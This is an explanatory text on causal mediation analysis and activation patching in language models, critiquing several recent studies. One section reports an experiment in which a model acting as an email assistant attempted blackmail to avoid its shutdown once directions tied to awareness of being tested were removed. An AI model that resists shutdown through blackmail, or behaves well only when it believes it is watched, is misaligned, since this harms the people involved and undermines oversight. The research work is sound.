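Confidence comes in degrees and may influence decisions such as whether to answer a question. The definitions of direct and indirect effects still apply, but a graded state is harder to isolate than a concept like "spider". A decision may also depend on several such states at once.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match how often the model was right. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty,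 its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

The first round had no option to abstain, so the decision to abstain can't have influenced the confidence measured then. But some other factor could cause both low confidence and abstention. To test whether confidence itself affects abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights.

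The researchers built a steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the fifth option available. In 25 of them, the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and in the other 25 the gap was small. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They then added or subtracted it at one layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

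### Multiplying the two steps of a path

Kumaran and colleagues then asked how the steering worked. It might change Gemma's confidence, or it might change how much confidence Gemma requires before it answers. They measured a mediator for each:

- The confidence shift is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
- The policy shift is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence. The researchers fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with it, and took the difference between the curves.

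Let $X$ be the strength of the steering, from −2 (towards low confidence) to 2 (towards high confidence). Let $M_1$ be the confidence shift, $M_2$ the policy shift, and $p$ the probability that Gemma abstains. The researchers fitted

$$M_1 = a_1 X + e_1, \qquad M_2 = a_2 X + e_2,$$

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the parts of the mediators that steering doesn't explain. The left side of the last equation is the log-odds of abstaining. One unit of steering changes the confidence shift by $a_1$, and each unit of the confidence shift changes the log-odds by $b_1$, so the indirect effect along this path is $a_1 b_1$. The direct effect is $c'$. The total effect, $c$, comes from a separate regression that leaves out both mediators.

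| Path | First step, $a$ | Second step, $b$ | Effect on the log-odds | Reported share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | | | −0.32 | |
| Total | | | −0.82 | |

The rounded numbers in the first row multiply to −0.57, so the published −0.55 was presumably calculated from unrounded ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two indirect paths together account for 93.3% of the total effect and that the confidence shift is the main mechanism.

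### Parts that add up to more than the whole

The direct effect is −0.32, which is 39% of the total effect of −0.82. If the indirect paths carried 93.3% of the total, only about 7% would remain for the direct path. The three parts add up to −1.09, or 133% of the total.

The percentages therefore depend heavily on how they are calculated. Dividing each part by the sum of the parts gives about 50% for the confidence shift, 20% for the policy shift and 29% for the direct path. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect leaves −0.50, so by that method the two mediators account for 61% of the total.

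In an ordinary linear regression, the parts would add up exactly, because substituting the equations for $M_1$ and $M_2$ into the equation for the outcome gives $X$ a coefficient of $c' + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, which equals $c$. With log-odds, the parts don't add up exactly, because the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds.

Suppose that half of the questions have log-odds of abstaining of 2, the other half have −2, and steering lowers both by 1. The probability of abstaining falls from 88% to 73% in the first half and from 12% to 5% in the second, so the overall rate falls from 50% to about 39%, or from 0 to −0.45 in log-odds. A regression that ignores the two kinds of question would give an effect of −0.45, and one that includes them would give −1. Steering did not change which kind any question was, so nothing was mediated, yet the direct effect is 222%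 of the total.

The same thing can happen when a researcher adds mediators to a logistic regression. The mediators explain some of the variation between questions, which tends to make the coefficients larger. The indirect effects in the table come from the regression with the mediators, while the total comes from the regression without them. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the parts don't add up exactly, attribute this to the nonlinear model, and say that the relative contributions remain interpretable. That claim is reasonable for comparing one path with another. The confidence shift is the largest path, and the direct path is larger than the policy path.

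Most of the excess seems to come from the policy shift. With the confidence shift as the only mediator and difficulty controlled for, the indirect effect was −0.60, the direct effect −0.30 and the total −0.84, so the parts exceeded the total by only 6%. The policy shift is an unusual mediator because it is a function of confidence fitted to the same decisions it is meant to explain. The −0.22 is therefore probably the least reliable number in the table.

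One remedy is to use the fitted regression to predict the abstention rate for each combination of steering and mediator values. The natural direct and total indirect effects calculated from those rates add up exactly to the total effect, as they do for any model.

### Measuring a mediator and setting it

Multiplying coefficients also assumes that no hidden factor affects both confidence and abstention, an assumption that patching avoids. The researchers chose the steering strength but only observed the confidence shift, so $b_1$ would include the influence of any such factor.

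A linear example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that steering affects a confidence measure $M$ and an outcome $Y$ by separate routes, and that a hidden factor $u$ affects both:

$$M = aX + u, \qquad Y = cX + u.$$

$M$ has no effect on $Y$ here. But $u = M - aX$, so

$$Y = (c - a)X + M.$$

A regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $M$ would give $M$ a coefficient of 1 and yield an estimated indirect effect of $a$. If $a$ equaled $c$, the estimated indirect effect would equal the whole effect, even though the mediator does nothing. Randomizing the steering wouldn't help, because $u$ connects the mediator to the outcome.

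Kumaran and colleagues state the assumption that steering and abstention have no hidden common causes, which is safe because the experimenters set the steering themselves. The risk is that confidence and abstention have a hidden common cause. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing each question's steered and unsteered runs and by controlling for difficulty. The confidence shift then accounted for a reported 71.0% of steering's effect on abstention when difficulty was measured by GPT-4o's accuracy, and 70.5% when it was measured by Gemma's own. These controls don't rule out every common cause. For example, the steering vector might make Gemma more cautious in general, which could lower its confidence and separately make it abstain.

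A researcher with access to the activations can avoid this problem by setting the mediator directly. They could steer at layer 30, clamp a confidence direction in a later layer to its value in the unsteered run, and record how much abstention still changes. This would measure the natural direct effect without a regression or an assumption about hidden causes. The researcher would still have to show that the clamped direction represents confidence.

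The confidence shift is too close to the outcome for such a test to be informative. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The confidence shift is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. The gap before steering and the shift together determine the decision, so steering can't change the decision without changing the gap. The direct effect of −0.32 must therefore come from the form of the regression, which doesn't include the starting gap.

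A related weakness is that the steering vector may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, which is to abstain. The average probability of abstaining was 12% in one of the two groups of questions used to build the vector and 27% in the other. One could check by steering with it in the first round, which has no such option, and measuring whether Gemma's confidence in its answers still changes.

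Other results in the study suggest a better candidate for the mediator. The researchers showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. These ratings predicted abstention in all four models even after controlling for the first measure of confidence, although they were worse than that measure at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, linear probes on the activation just before the answer predicted both measures, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 for the probability and 0.39 for the rating. That activation came from the first round, so it can't contain a decision to abstain. Patching the confidence-predicting part of this activation from one question into another would test how much of a question's effect on abstention passes through it, whereas the published shares cover only the effect of steering.

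The policy is easier to set directly, because a prompt can state it. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds made it abstain more often, and its first-round confidence still predicted abstention about as strongly as the threshold did. But GPT-4o did not apply the rule exactly. According to the fitted model, at 80% confidence it would abstain half the time when the threshold was only about 46%.

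### Removing the awareness of being tested

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines this in a fictional scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

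The researchers collected 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the directions for these tokens at every token position in the middle layers and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

| | Ordinary runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
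| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The fall in stated awareness is the weaker of the two results. Lens directions control how readily a model produces particular words, so removing the direction for "fake" might stop the model from writing that the scenario is fake while it still recognises the test. Suppressing those words doesn't explain the blackmail, because none of them is a way of refusing. The change in the model's written reasoning also fits a loss of awareness. Without the directions, the model treated the shutdown as a real threat, and in some runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option.

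With 180 runs, the 95% interval for the blackmail rate is roughly 4–12%, though the true interval is probably wider because the runs come from only six prompts. The model still declined in about 93% of the runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Awareness of being tested therefore contributes to the good behaviour, and the model's ethical reasoning appears to contribute too, which is also what the researchers conclude.

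In 29% of the ordinary runs, or about 52, the model did not say that it was being tested, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. At the 7% rate, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. The model may have recognised the test in some of these runs without saying so. Alternatively, the removal may have changed more than awareness. Tokens such as "scenarios" and "hypoth" could also help a model think through the consequences of an action, and losing them might make its decisions worse.

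The experiment does not measure what share of the effect is mediated by awareness of being tested, because it has no counterfactual prompt. To estimate that share, researchers would need a matched version of the scenario that the model treats as real. The difference in blackmail rates between the two versions would be the total effect. Researchers could then transfer only the awareness component between the runs and measure how much of the difference this reproduces.

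### Scoring a whole response

A reader can mark blackmail as present or absent once the model has finished writing. Patching experiments usually need a finer measure, and the effect on one token may be a poor measure of a quality such as style. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score the probability of an entire response. For example, they ask a model "What is time?" once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and keep both responses. Then they run the prose prompt again, replace one attention head's output with its value from the verse run, and compare the probabilities the model now assigns to the two responses.

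Let $x$ be the prose prompt, $r$ the prose response, $r'$ the verse response and $z'$ the head's output in the verse run. The score is

$$S = \log P(r' \mid x, z') - \log P(r \mid x, z').$$

To get the log probability of each response, the model scores every token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and these log probabilities are summed. The two responses are already written, so no judge has to read new text.

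$S$ is a head's score in the patched run, and the head's indirect effect is $S$ minus the score in the unpatched run. Suppose the difference in log probability is −40 on the prose prompt, −35 after the patch and 60 on the verse prompt. The indirect effect is then $-35 - (-40) = 5$, the total effect is $60 - (-40) = 100$, and the share mediated is 5%. Ranking heads by $S$ gives the same order as ranking them by indirect effect, because the subtraction takes the same number from every head's score.

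Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the ranking to decide which heads to steer. They tested refusal, verse and criticism of a user's poem in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and counted a response as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended quality, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rates were:

| How the researchers chose the heads | Average success rate |
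|---|---|
| Patching | 40% |
| Linear approximation of patching | 40% |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 26% |

The linear approximation estimates the effect of every head from two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes much less compute than patching each head separately. Choosing heads by setting their outputs to zero did no better than choosing them at random. Zeroing doesn't use a verse run, so it can't show what a head would contribute if the instruction changed.

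Patching did better than probing on average, but for verse in Qwen1.5-14B, one steering method succeeded 45% of the time with heads chosen by probes and 20% with heads chosen by patching. Some tasks were also too easy to distinguish good choices of heads from bad ones. On the original prompts, steering a random 3% of heads made a model's feedback more critical in every case. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for critical feedback, compared with 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. In some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. The ranking can find heads that influence a whole response, but successful steering doesn't show that most of the instruction's effect normally passes through them.

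### Scoring harmful text by its first token

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use a measure that needs no written response. They pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ be the model's probabilities for the next token after each prompt, and $P^*$ the probabilities after the harmful prompt when a component takes its value from the harmless run. They define the indirect effect as

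$$\text{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P^* - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over the vocabulary. A positive value means that the patch brought the output closer to the harmless run's output, and a negative value means that it moved the output further away.

In six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, Ganguli and Moraffah found positive effects in the late layers, near-zero effects in the middle layers and negative effects in the last layer. Late MLPs had larger effects than attention blocks, though the size varied from about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B to 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. They propose that late MLPs produce a signal of harmfulness, and that a small set of neurons in the last layer uses this signal to determine whether the model complies or refuses.

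The measurements don't support an account that specific. They cover only the first token of the reply, and they reflect any difference between the prompts, including the difference between books and bombs. In the one pair examined in detail, patching layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the largest reported effect, 0.26, and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". Neither token is recognisably the start of a refusal or a bomb tutorial. Testing pairs of harmless prompts on different topics would show how much of the effect comes from the topic alone.

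The whole-layer results are also hard to reconcile with the described method. Ganguli and Moraffah say that they replaced all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run. Replacing the full residual stream at matching positions always reproduces the other run's output, so the effect should have been at its maximum in every layer, including the last. Values near or below zero suggest that the patch replaced less than the full stream or that the positions in the two prompts did not match. Until that is clear, the negative effect in the last layer is poor evidence for a refusal mechanism there.

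### What the front-door conditions claim

Some researchers use mediation to justify a steering method in advance. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, appeal to Pearl's front-door criterion, which allows a researcher to estimate a cause's effect even when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. The standard example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a gene might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Data on tar can reveal the effect of smoking if three conditions hold:

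1. All of smoking's effect on cancer passes through tar.
2. No hidden factor influences both smoking and tar.
3. Once we account for smoking, no hidden factor influences both tar and cancer.

Doan and colleagues take the prompt $X$ as the cause and the activation $H$ at one layer as the mediator. With $do(\cdot)$ for a value that the experimenter sets, their theorem gives the effect of adding a steering vector $\delta$ to an activation $h$ as

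$$P(Y \mid do(H = h + \delta)) = \sum_{h'} P(Y \mid H = h + \delta, X = x)\,P(H = h' \mid X = x).$$

The first factor doesn't depend on $h'$, and the second factors sum to 1, so the right side equals $P(Y \mid H = h + \delta, X = x)$, the output with the steered activation in place. A researcher can get this by running the model, so the formula isn't needed for a network.

The theorem requires that no hidden factor influences both the activation and the output. Doan and colleagues say this is true by construction because the model's later weights are fixed. The theorem also requires that the relevant activations have some chance of occurring given the prompt. But a fixed network produces only one activation for each prompt, so the steered activation can't occur for that prompt without steering. According to Mishra and colleagues' theorem, almost surely no other prompt would produce it either.

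A more serious problem is that the argument applies to the whole residual stream, which carries every effect of the prompt, but the method steers only part of it. The method learns a steering vector and a mask that selects some of the activation's dimensions. The other dimensions also carry information from the prompt to the output, so the selected ones do not meet the first front-door condition. Doan and colleagues also use "natural direct effect" for unwanted changes outside the mask, which is not the term's standard meaning.

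Steering with the masks works well. On a scale from 1 to 4, it raised power-seeking in Llama-2-7b to 2.87, compared with 2.94 for a vector that uses every dimension, and raised wealth-seeking in Mistral-7B to 3.96, compared with 3.98. Doan and colleagues say the masks use 10–30% of the dimensions, but that is the target range. Their measurements of actual sparsity imply that the masks use about 29–34% for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and 43–45% for hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

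Their evidence that the mask finds the mediators is that 26.7% of the dimensions contained 94.3% of the change in activations caused by steering. They steered at layer 15 and measured the change at layer 16. The residual stream carries anything added to it forward to the next layer, so the change would be concentrated in the steered dimensions even if the model never used them. A better test would copy only those dimensions from one prompt's run into another's and compare the change in behaviour with the change from copying the whole activation.

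## When does a mediation estimate mislead?

A patching experiment can make the answer seem to depend on a concept more or less than it does. The network may have backup routes or several mediators in a row, averaging across prompts may hide a pattern, or the vector may be a poor match for the concept. One more run, or a closer look at the individual prompts, usually reveals the problem.

### Mediators that can replace each other

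Suppose two mediators, A and B, each have the value 1 under the original prompt $x$ and 0 under the counterfactual prompt $x'$. If either one is enough to make the output 1, then patching A's counterfactual value into the original run changes nothing, because B is still 1. Restoring A's original value in the counterfactual run returns the output to 1. If the output needs both mediators, the results reverse: patching A changes the output to 0, and restoring A has no effect.

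| Output | Patch A into the original run | Restore A in the counterfactual run | Patch A and B into the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is 1 | Stays at 1 (0%) | Rises from 0 to 1 (100%) | Falls from 1 to 0 (100%) |
| 1 only if both are 1 | Falls from 1 to 0 (100%) | Stays at 0 (0%) | Falls from 1 to 0 (100%) |
| Average of A and B | Falls from 1 to 0.5 (50%) | Rises from 0 to 0.5 (50%) | Falls from 1 to 0 (100%) |

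The first column of percentages uses the pure indirect effect, and the second uses the total indirect effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives the general rule that patching into the original run finds every part of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, while restoring does the opposite.

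A researcher who only patches into the original run will understate the importance of a redundant concept, possibly estimating it as zero. Patching in both directions reveals the problem, and patching both mediators together confirms it. A search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour has the same weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that such a set needs only one input to each OR gate, so it can leave out a component that the model uses on every prompt.

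In real models, the two directions agree most when the prompts are very similar. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word. On sentences about John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the two names were swapped, but only 0.509 when the second prompt differed more. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

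The paper explains this with a formula for the interaction between a mediator and everything that bypasses it:

$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here, $\delta_M$ is the change that the new prompt makes in the mediator's output, $\delta_B$ is the change it makes in everything else that reaches the same point, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction shrinks as the prompts become more similar, which is a good reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible. It disappears if the later layers respond linearly.

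Patching every combination of components is rarely possible. The effect of patching a set equals the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The known circuit for the John and Mary sentences (the set of components that does the task) has 26 attention heads, so it has about 67 million interaction terms.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) therefore train a search to find sets of heads with large joint effects. The search starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that no single head has, and gradually shrinks them to isolate the heads that matter. A set of general-purpose heads may have a large effect on any task. To check whether a set matters only for the task in question, the researchers subtract the average damage that patching the same heads does to other tasks.

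### Self-repair

A backup may also become active only after the main component fails. *The Hydra Effect* studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. For 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original first choice.

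The model compensated in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the first choice's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

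Only one of the two kinds of compensation makes a mediation estimate misleading. Suppose a component adds 2 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. If a backup was inactive until the removal and then added 1.4, the component supplied the full 2 in the ordinary run, and 0.6 understates its role. If instead a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds, the first contributes a net 0.6 in ordinary runs too, so the estimate is correct.

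Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is mostly the second kind, which they call a counterweight. They treat an intervention as a dose $\lambda$ and describe the response of a later unit $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is a constant and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the same with or without ablation. On a task about judging facts, 68 of 81 directions followed this straight line across four models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) likewise reports that layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token, even when nobody has intervened.

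The usual remedy for self-repair is to clamp later components at their original values during the patch. In the example, this gives an effect of 2 in both cases, which is correct for the backup but too large for the counterweight, because the subtraction of 1.4 stays in place after the patch removes the signal it normally offsets. A researcher should therefore check whether the later component was already subtracting from the logit in the ordinary run. Removing the signal in several steps also helps, since a backup that switches on at some threshold would not respond linearly.

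Clamping can reverse the ranking of heads by estimated effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, without clamping, patching the heads that copy the right name had an effect of 0.14, while patching their backups had an effect of 0.74. When they clamped random selections of later heads and averaged the results, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The unclamped estimate was clearly too low for the main heads, but 1.16 may be too high, because the model also has heads that make the right name less likely and may counteract the main heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes the backups as the heads whose scores are too low, so redundancy can lower the scores of either group.

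Self-repair can also undo a change to a concept. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a letter at each move. The best way to predict the next letter is to track the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. These probabilities make up the belief state, and linear probes recovered it from the language models' activations with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99.

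Balcells and colleagues then steered the belief state at one layer to match a different sequence, over the last 5,000 of 20,000 letters. They used probes in later layers to read the predictions the model was forming. When they steered at a layer beyond roughly the first third, the later layers usually held predictions that fit the new belief. When they steered at an earlier layer, the new predictions disappeared and the original ones came back. This pattern appeared in the Qwen and Llama models but not in the two Gemma models.

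They describe the reversal as apparent self-repair, but it may also be ordinary computation, with later layers still computing the belief state from the letters, which the steering did not change. Either way, a researcher who intervened only at an early layer would underestimate how much the belief state matters. Repeating the intervention at several depths reveals the underestimate, and holding the new value in place through the later layers prevents the model from restoring the old one.

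### Mediators in a chain

Suppose the spider prompt's effect on the answer passes first through the animal and then through the number of legs. Replacing the animal in a middle layer changes the answer completely, and so does replacing the leg count in a later layer. Each mediator carries 100% of the effect. Both figures are correct because the same effect passes through both mediators in turn, but they add up to 200%, so they can't be shares of a total.

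Partial overlap is harder to notice. Consider a network without interactions where changing the prompt moves the output by 10 units along four routes:

| Route | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through A, then B | 6 |
| Through A only | 2 |
| Through B only | 1 |
| Through neither | 1 |

Patching A gives a share of 80% and patching B gives 70%, which add up to 150%. To separate the routes, a researcher can patch A while clamping B at its original value. In this example, clamping B reduces the effect of A from 8 units to 2, so 6 of the 8 units pass through B. The clamped swaps in Claude, which kept the new concept out of J-space, were an experiment of this kind.

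Treating the shares as parts of a whole can lead to two errors. Adding them up overstates how much of the effect the two concepts explain together. If the leg count carries 100%, concluding that the animal contributes nothing understates the animal's importance.

Large effects at two components, A and B, don't prove that A affects the output through B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an alternative in which A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens A's signal. Ordinary patching can give the same results for both arrangements. Path patching distinguishes them by changing only what one component receives from another. If changing the direct connection from A to the output has an effect, A does not act only through B.

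### Shares above 100% and below zero

A mediator's share of the total effect becomes unstable when the total effect is small. Suppose a patch slightly damages the run and changes the logit difference by −0.5 regardless of the concept. This adds about 6 percentage points to the share if the total effect is −8, but 250 points if it is −0.2.

The total effect can also be small because opposing effects cancel, as with the contraceptive pill and thrombosis. If a concept lowers the logit difference by 8 while the direct route raises it by 6, the total effect is −2 and the concept's share of it is 400%, which overstates the concept's role if a reader takes it as a proportion. Changing the prompt while keeping the mediator at its original value reveals the cancellation by isolating the direct effect of +6.

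*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that, on sentences about John and Mary, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7 (roughly 130% of the effect of replacing all the heads). Also replacing the other 118 heads then raised it by about 1.

A circuit can appear to recover more than 100% of the model's performance if it leaves out such opposing heads or other components that work against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two measures of how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's performance. The area under the recovery curve counts any recovery above 100% as an improvement, while the distance between the curve and 100% counts it as an error.

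Some researchers cut shares off at 0 and 1. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on claims of AI consciousness, does this when it measures how far a patch brings one run's output back to that of another:

$$M = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(1 - \frac{J_{\text{patch}}}{J_{\text{base}}}\right),$$

where $J_{\text{base}}$ and $J_{\text{patch}}$ are the differences between the two outputs before and after the patch. These differences can't be negative, so $M$ could never exceed 1 anyway. The clipping only affects patches that push the outputs further apart, which then count as 0, the same as patches that do nothing.

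The researchers calculated $M$ only when $J_{\text{base}}$ exceeded a preset threshold. This avoids dividing by tiny numbers but limits the result to prompts with a large enough effect. They also searched all layers and several positions and reported the highest value for each prompt. These maximums averaged 1.000 for Qwen, Phi and Llama. As the researchers acknowledge, this is evidence that a strong causal route exists somewhere, not that every layer contributes equally. The highest value from a search also tends to overstate the importance of the place where it occurred. Measuring the effect there again on new prompts would correct for this.

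### Variation between prompts

An average share of 50% can describe very different models. Suppose that the total effect is −8 on each of four prompts:

| Prompt | Indirect effect in model 1 | Indirect effect in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Average share | 50% | 50% |

In the first model, the concept carries half of the effect on every prompt. In the second, it carries all of the effect on prompts 1 and 2 and none on prompts 3 and 4. The second model's average is therefore too low for the first two prompts and too high for the others.

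Averaging effects with opposite signs can make an important variable seem irrelevant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites a medical study of infection with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, so the average effect over all ages could have been near zero. Similarly, a concept that raises an answer's logit by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

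An average effect can hide differences between prompts, which researchers can detect by plotting the effect for each prompt. If the effects form groups, they should test the same grouping on new prompts, because some patterns will appear by chance in any small sample.

### Directions that miss the concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swaps countries, months, animals and number words, and both averaging and the choice of direction matter in these swaps. The swaps test what the paper calls broadcast, meaning that different parts of Claude's computation can use the same lens vector. For example, the same swap of France for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent to those for China.

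The overall success rate of 40% (76 of 192 trials) averages over categories that behave differently. Swaps of countries succeeded most reliably, and swaps of number words did poorly. The researchers could predict much of this from the cosine similarity, in the ordinary runs, between the activation and the lens vector for the original concept. This similarity is close to 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and swaps tended to fail when it was low.

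A weak match has two possible explanations, and the researchers leave both open for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, and the failed swaps would then correctly show that the lens vectors play little part in the answer. Or it may represent the numbers in a way that the lens vectors for "three" and "four" don't match well. The swap would then have left most of the concept in place, and its failure would understate how much the answer depends on the number.

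When a lens swap fails to change the answer, patching in the whole activation from a prompt with a different number would help show why. If the patch changes the answer, the information does pass through that place in the network. A researcher could then build a vector for each number by averaging its activations over many prompts, and repeat the swap with those vectors. If the new swap works, the first one failed because of the lens vectors.

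Doubling the swap strength raised the number of successes to 101, which suggests that some of the original failures came from swaps that were too weak. However, a doubled swap doesn't measure an indirect effect. A poorly chosen direction can also make a concept seem more important than it is, as in the subspace illusion. Patching the whole activation helps reveal that problem too.

### The smallest push that changes an answer

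A researcher can also measure how strong an intervention must be to change the answer, instead of choosing one strength. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal robustness margin as the smallest intervention that changes the meaning of an answer. It calls an answer with a small margin mechanistically uncertain, because slightly disturbing the computation behind it would have produced a different answer. The term describes how fragile the model's computation is, not how confident a researcher should be that they have identified the right mechanism.

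Their experiments used three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five sets of questions. For each question, they read the top lens token just before the answer in each of the last ten layers and chose the most frequent one. They then steered all ten layers towards or away from that token. The added vector's length was a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's length, and they raised $\alpha$ from 0.01 in steps of 0.01 until the answer changed or $\alpha$ reached 0.50. Steering ten layers together made it harder for the model to restore the original concept.

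Correct answers had larger average margins than incorrect ones in every model and on every set of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the average was 0.127 for correct answers and 0.043 for incorrect ones. But the difference was often small. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that the incorrect one had the smaller margin ranged from 56% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

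A simple calculation shows what the margin depends on. Suppose that an answer leads its closest rival by a logit difference of $D$, and that steering reduces this lead by $s$ for each unit of $\alpha$. The answer changes at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{D}{s}.$$

With $D = 4$ and $s = 20$, the margin is 0.2. It falls to 0.05 if the lead $D$ is only 1, and rises to 0.8 if $D$ stays at 4 but $s$ is 5. So a large margin can mean that the model strongly prefers its answer, or that the answer hardly depends on the steered concept. Treating a large margin as evidence that the answer depends firmly on the concept would overstate how central the concept is. Patching the concept from a counterfactual prompt would distinguish the two cases. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the answer's fragility is specific to the concept.

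If the margin depended only on the size of the lead, it would add little to ordinary measures of confidence. Komanduri and colleagues tested this by combining the margin with such measures to predict which answers were wrong. Adding it improved predictions based on how often repeated answers agreed. For example, the score for Gemma-3-12B on trivia questions rose from 0.653 to 0.752, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On medical questions, though, adding the margin to the probability of the most likely token made predictions slightly worse in all three models.

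They also trained the models on facts about selected people, places and works, then compared the margins before and after. Llama's accuracy on questions about these subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%. For the 427 answers that changed from wrong to right, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. The average margin fell slightly, from 0.043 to 0.037, on questions about subjects left out of the training. This fits the idea that learning a fact makes the computation behind it more stable. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the average margin rose by 0.018 on the trained subjects and by 0.016 on the others, so learning the facts probably explains little of that increase.

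## Does a model learn to represent a concept before it learns to use it?

Most of the experiments so far studied fully trained models. During training, a concept might become detectable inside the model long before any answer depends on it, and a mediator in one version of the model might have no effect on the answer in a later one. Researchers can test both possibilities with checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training.

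### Reading and steering during training

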